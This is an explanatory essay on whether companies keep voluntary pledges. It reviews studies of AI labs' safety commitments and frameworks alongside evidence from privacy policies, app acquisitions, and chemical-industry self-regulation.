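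The last row has two figures because of Palantir, a data analysis company. The researchers gave it full marks by default in their detailed results, since as far as they knew it did not build frontier models. The average is 23% with those marks and 17% without them.

The top score is also inflated, because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so passed the watermarking indicators without doing anything. Without those four indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

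A score of 52% reflects what companies disclosed, so it does not mean that they broke 48% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for detecting insider threats would score zero if it kept the programme secret, and it might have good security reasons to do so. Still, at least one company passed each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

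A pass doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit for any adequate step, even if the company also did something that conflicted with it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study is best read as a measure of how much companies were willing to show the public after promising to behave responsibly, and most of them did poorly on it.

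### Who published a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. About half of them had also signed the White House commitments. The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline of 10 February 2025 and mainly required a public document.

The Midas Project (2025), the campaign group that later accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, graded all 16 companies when the deadline passed. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

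The main weakness of these grades is that they combine two kinds of failure. Some companies had published nothing, while Meta had published a framework that the group considered incomplete. The grades also depend on one campaign group's opinion of what makes a good framework. Reasonable people could disagree, for instance, about whether Google had fulfilled the pledge, because its framework said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

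Later counts show that many companies missed the deadline by many months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that four more companies had joined the pledge, bringing the total to 20, but that only 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025. At least eight signatories therefore had none ten months after the original deadline. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai both signed in Seoul and still had no framework in June 2026.

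It is often hard to hold companies to the frameworks that do exist. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found that a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would reach only 54%. The median score was about 18%. The study also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company may therefore have no known broken promises because its promises were too vague to check.

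### How many labs weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) provides the best evidence that Anthropic's retreat was not unusual. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, on topics ranging from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. It used public documents and news reports up to 3 June, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

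Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The average across the nine companies was roughly a D+.

The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, the fifth being xAI, so most of the leading labs that made detailed safety promises have weakened or abandoned their promise to pause.

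These four companies also received the four highest grades. A company that never promised to pause has no such promise to weaken, so ranking AI companies by fewest reversals would put DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul pledge and has no framework, ahead of Anthropic. The frameworks had improved in other respects. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes in more detail how it identifies risks.

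The grades deserve more caution than the finding about pauses. Reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked, not every reviewer graded every area, and the individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long urged aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. None of this has much bearing on whether a pledge became weaker, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of the text. But the index doesn't list every promise each company made, so it can't show what proportion of them survived.

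### A million privacy policies

For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos, Acar and colleagues collected just over a million English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, going back over two decades. They began with sites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019. For each site, a program searched the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, for one policy from each half of every year. A second program removed documents that were not privacy policies, and about 98% of the documents it kept were real policies.

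The typical privacy policy doubled in length over 20 years, to 1,522 words in 2019, and became harder to read. More than a fifth of sites had a policy that referred readers to at least one other policy. As with the AI frameworks, a longer policy did not necessarily give people a better idea of what the company would do.

Amos and colleagues also compared the policies with earlier studies that had measured how many websites track their visitors. The policies mentioned common tracking technologies, and the outside companies involved, far less often than those measurements implied they should. This suggests that silence about data collection is widespread, not limited to a few notorious companies. But leaving something out doesn't always break a promise, and because the comparison used totals, it doesn't show which sites were at fault.

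The archive's main weakness for studying pledges is that it contains companies' policies but no record of whether the companies followed them. Old copies of Gateway Learning's policy would show that the company replaced a strict promise with a loose one, but not that it had already been breaking the strict one. OkCupid's transfer of photos would not appear in the archive.

Two copies a year can also miss a promise that a company makes and withdraws within a few months. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) reduced this problem by collecting policies monthly from March 2020. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) took a similar approach to AI companies, using software to find sentence-level changes between successive versions of each policy. The same method could identify every promise that AI labs have added, softened or deleted. A person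 would still have to judge which changes matter, since deleting one "never" can be more important than adding ten paragraphs.

### Apps that changed owners

A company's new owner may want more data even if the privacy policy hardly changes. In *Big Tech Acquisitions*, Affeldt and Kesler (2021) studied about 50 apps in Google's app store that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft had bought. The new owners discontinued about half of them. The rest tended to become free, but also to ask for more permissions that affect privacy, such as access to a phone's contacts or location.

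This fits what happened at WhatsApp, which dropped its one-dollar fee in 2016 and began sharing data with Facebook the same year. It also suggests that WhatsApp was not an isolated case. But 50 apps is a small sample, and half of them disappeared. Permissions show only what an app can collect, and the study did not examine whether the apps had promised anything different before the sale. A new owner might also request users' locations because it has added a map to the app.

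### Responsible Care and the missing penalties

Other industries' public pledges are old enough for researchers to measure what happened afterwards. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main trade association of the US chemical industry, fearing stricter regulation and the loss of public trust, started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The association did not set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

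*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members then polluted less. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government each year, so the researchers could follow both members and non-members from before the programme began until the mid-1990s. Because a large refinery emits more than a small paint factory however well it is run, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each one was above or below that.

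Members had been dirtier than comparable companies before joining, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Dirty companies gain the most from that reputation, much as dubious websites gained the most from TRUSTe's privacy seal.

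The study relied on the companies' self-reported emissions figures. It measured only pollution, so it could have missed improvements in areas such as transport safety or emergency planning. Non-members may also have cleaned up partly because Responsible Care had raised expectations of everyone, in which case the programme did more good than the comparison suggests.

The Seoul pledge resembles Responsible Care as it was in those years. Governments helped arrange the pledge, but a company that signed it but published nothing faced no penalty beyond a bad grade from a campaign group.

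### When promises to self-police worked

Short and Toffel (2010) reached a more encouraging result in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a study of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. During that time, the Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce or waive penalties for companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Plants that accepted this offer committed to policing themselves. The researchers compared what happened next at these plants and at similar plants that had not made the commitment.

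Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through, which is discouraging because they most need to improve.

Plants that volunteered followed through more often than plants that made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that close inspection supports managers who already want to obey the law, whereas a direct threat can turn the commitment into a way to make the regulator go away. They still concluded that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

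The study's main difficulty is that official records contain only the violations regulators find. If inspectors visit a plant less often after it promises to police itself, its record may improve even if its conduct doesn't. The result therefore depends on accounting correctly for how often inspectors visited.

King and Lenox's findings suggest that a pledge needs a penalty for breaking it, and Short and Toffel's suggest that somebody also has to inspect. These findings are compatible, because regular inspection under an existing law is different from demanding a promise under threat. California's law on safety frameworks has penalties but no routine inspections. The EU's AI Office is closer to the regulator in Short and Toffel's study, because it can demand information from a lab before anything has gone wrong. Chemical plants are much easier to inspect than AI labs, because a regulator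 can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit.

### Did the oversight cause the good behaviour?

Companies that accept outside audits may break fewer privacy pledges because they were already more reliable, rather than because of the audits. Suppose one of ten companies that accept audits later breaks its pledge, while four of ten that refuse them break theirs. The audits may have prevented three broken pledges, or they may have prevented none if, for example, only companies with nothing to hide let auditors in.

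*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. But the paper suggests that the July signers' practices already fitted the commitments better when they signed. The forum's members also include some of the richest companies, which can afford large safety teams and people to write about their work.

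The bias can also make a programme look worse than it is. Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of emissions would have made the programme look harmful even if it had done nothing. King and Lenox partly avoided this by looking at how each company changed over time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later used a statistical method designed to correct for companies' choice to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, but the two studies used different methods and neither found the benefit that the industry promised.

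No study of AI pledges has both tracked companies over time and compared them with similar companies that made no promises. The White House study scored each company once, so it cannot show what changed after the company signed. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, so researchers can follow the same companies over time, but the index has no comparable group of labs that made no promises. Such a group may never exist, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

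Laws provide a better test than voluntary schemes because companies cannot choose whether to be covered. The GDPR applied to nearly every website with European users at once, and Amos and colleagues found that it led to the most widespread changes in privacy policies in a decade. This is fairly strong evidence that a law can change what companies write. Researchers could test whether newer AI laws change what labs do by comparing the same lab's behavior in places with different rules, such as Europe and a US state that has no AI safety law. This comparison will work only if the lab behaves differently in the two places. Google says it keeps its Fitbit pledge everywhere, and a lab that trains one model for the whole world may also find it convenient to follow the strictest rule for all users.
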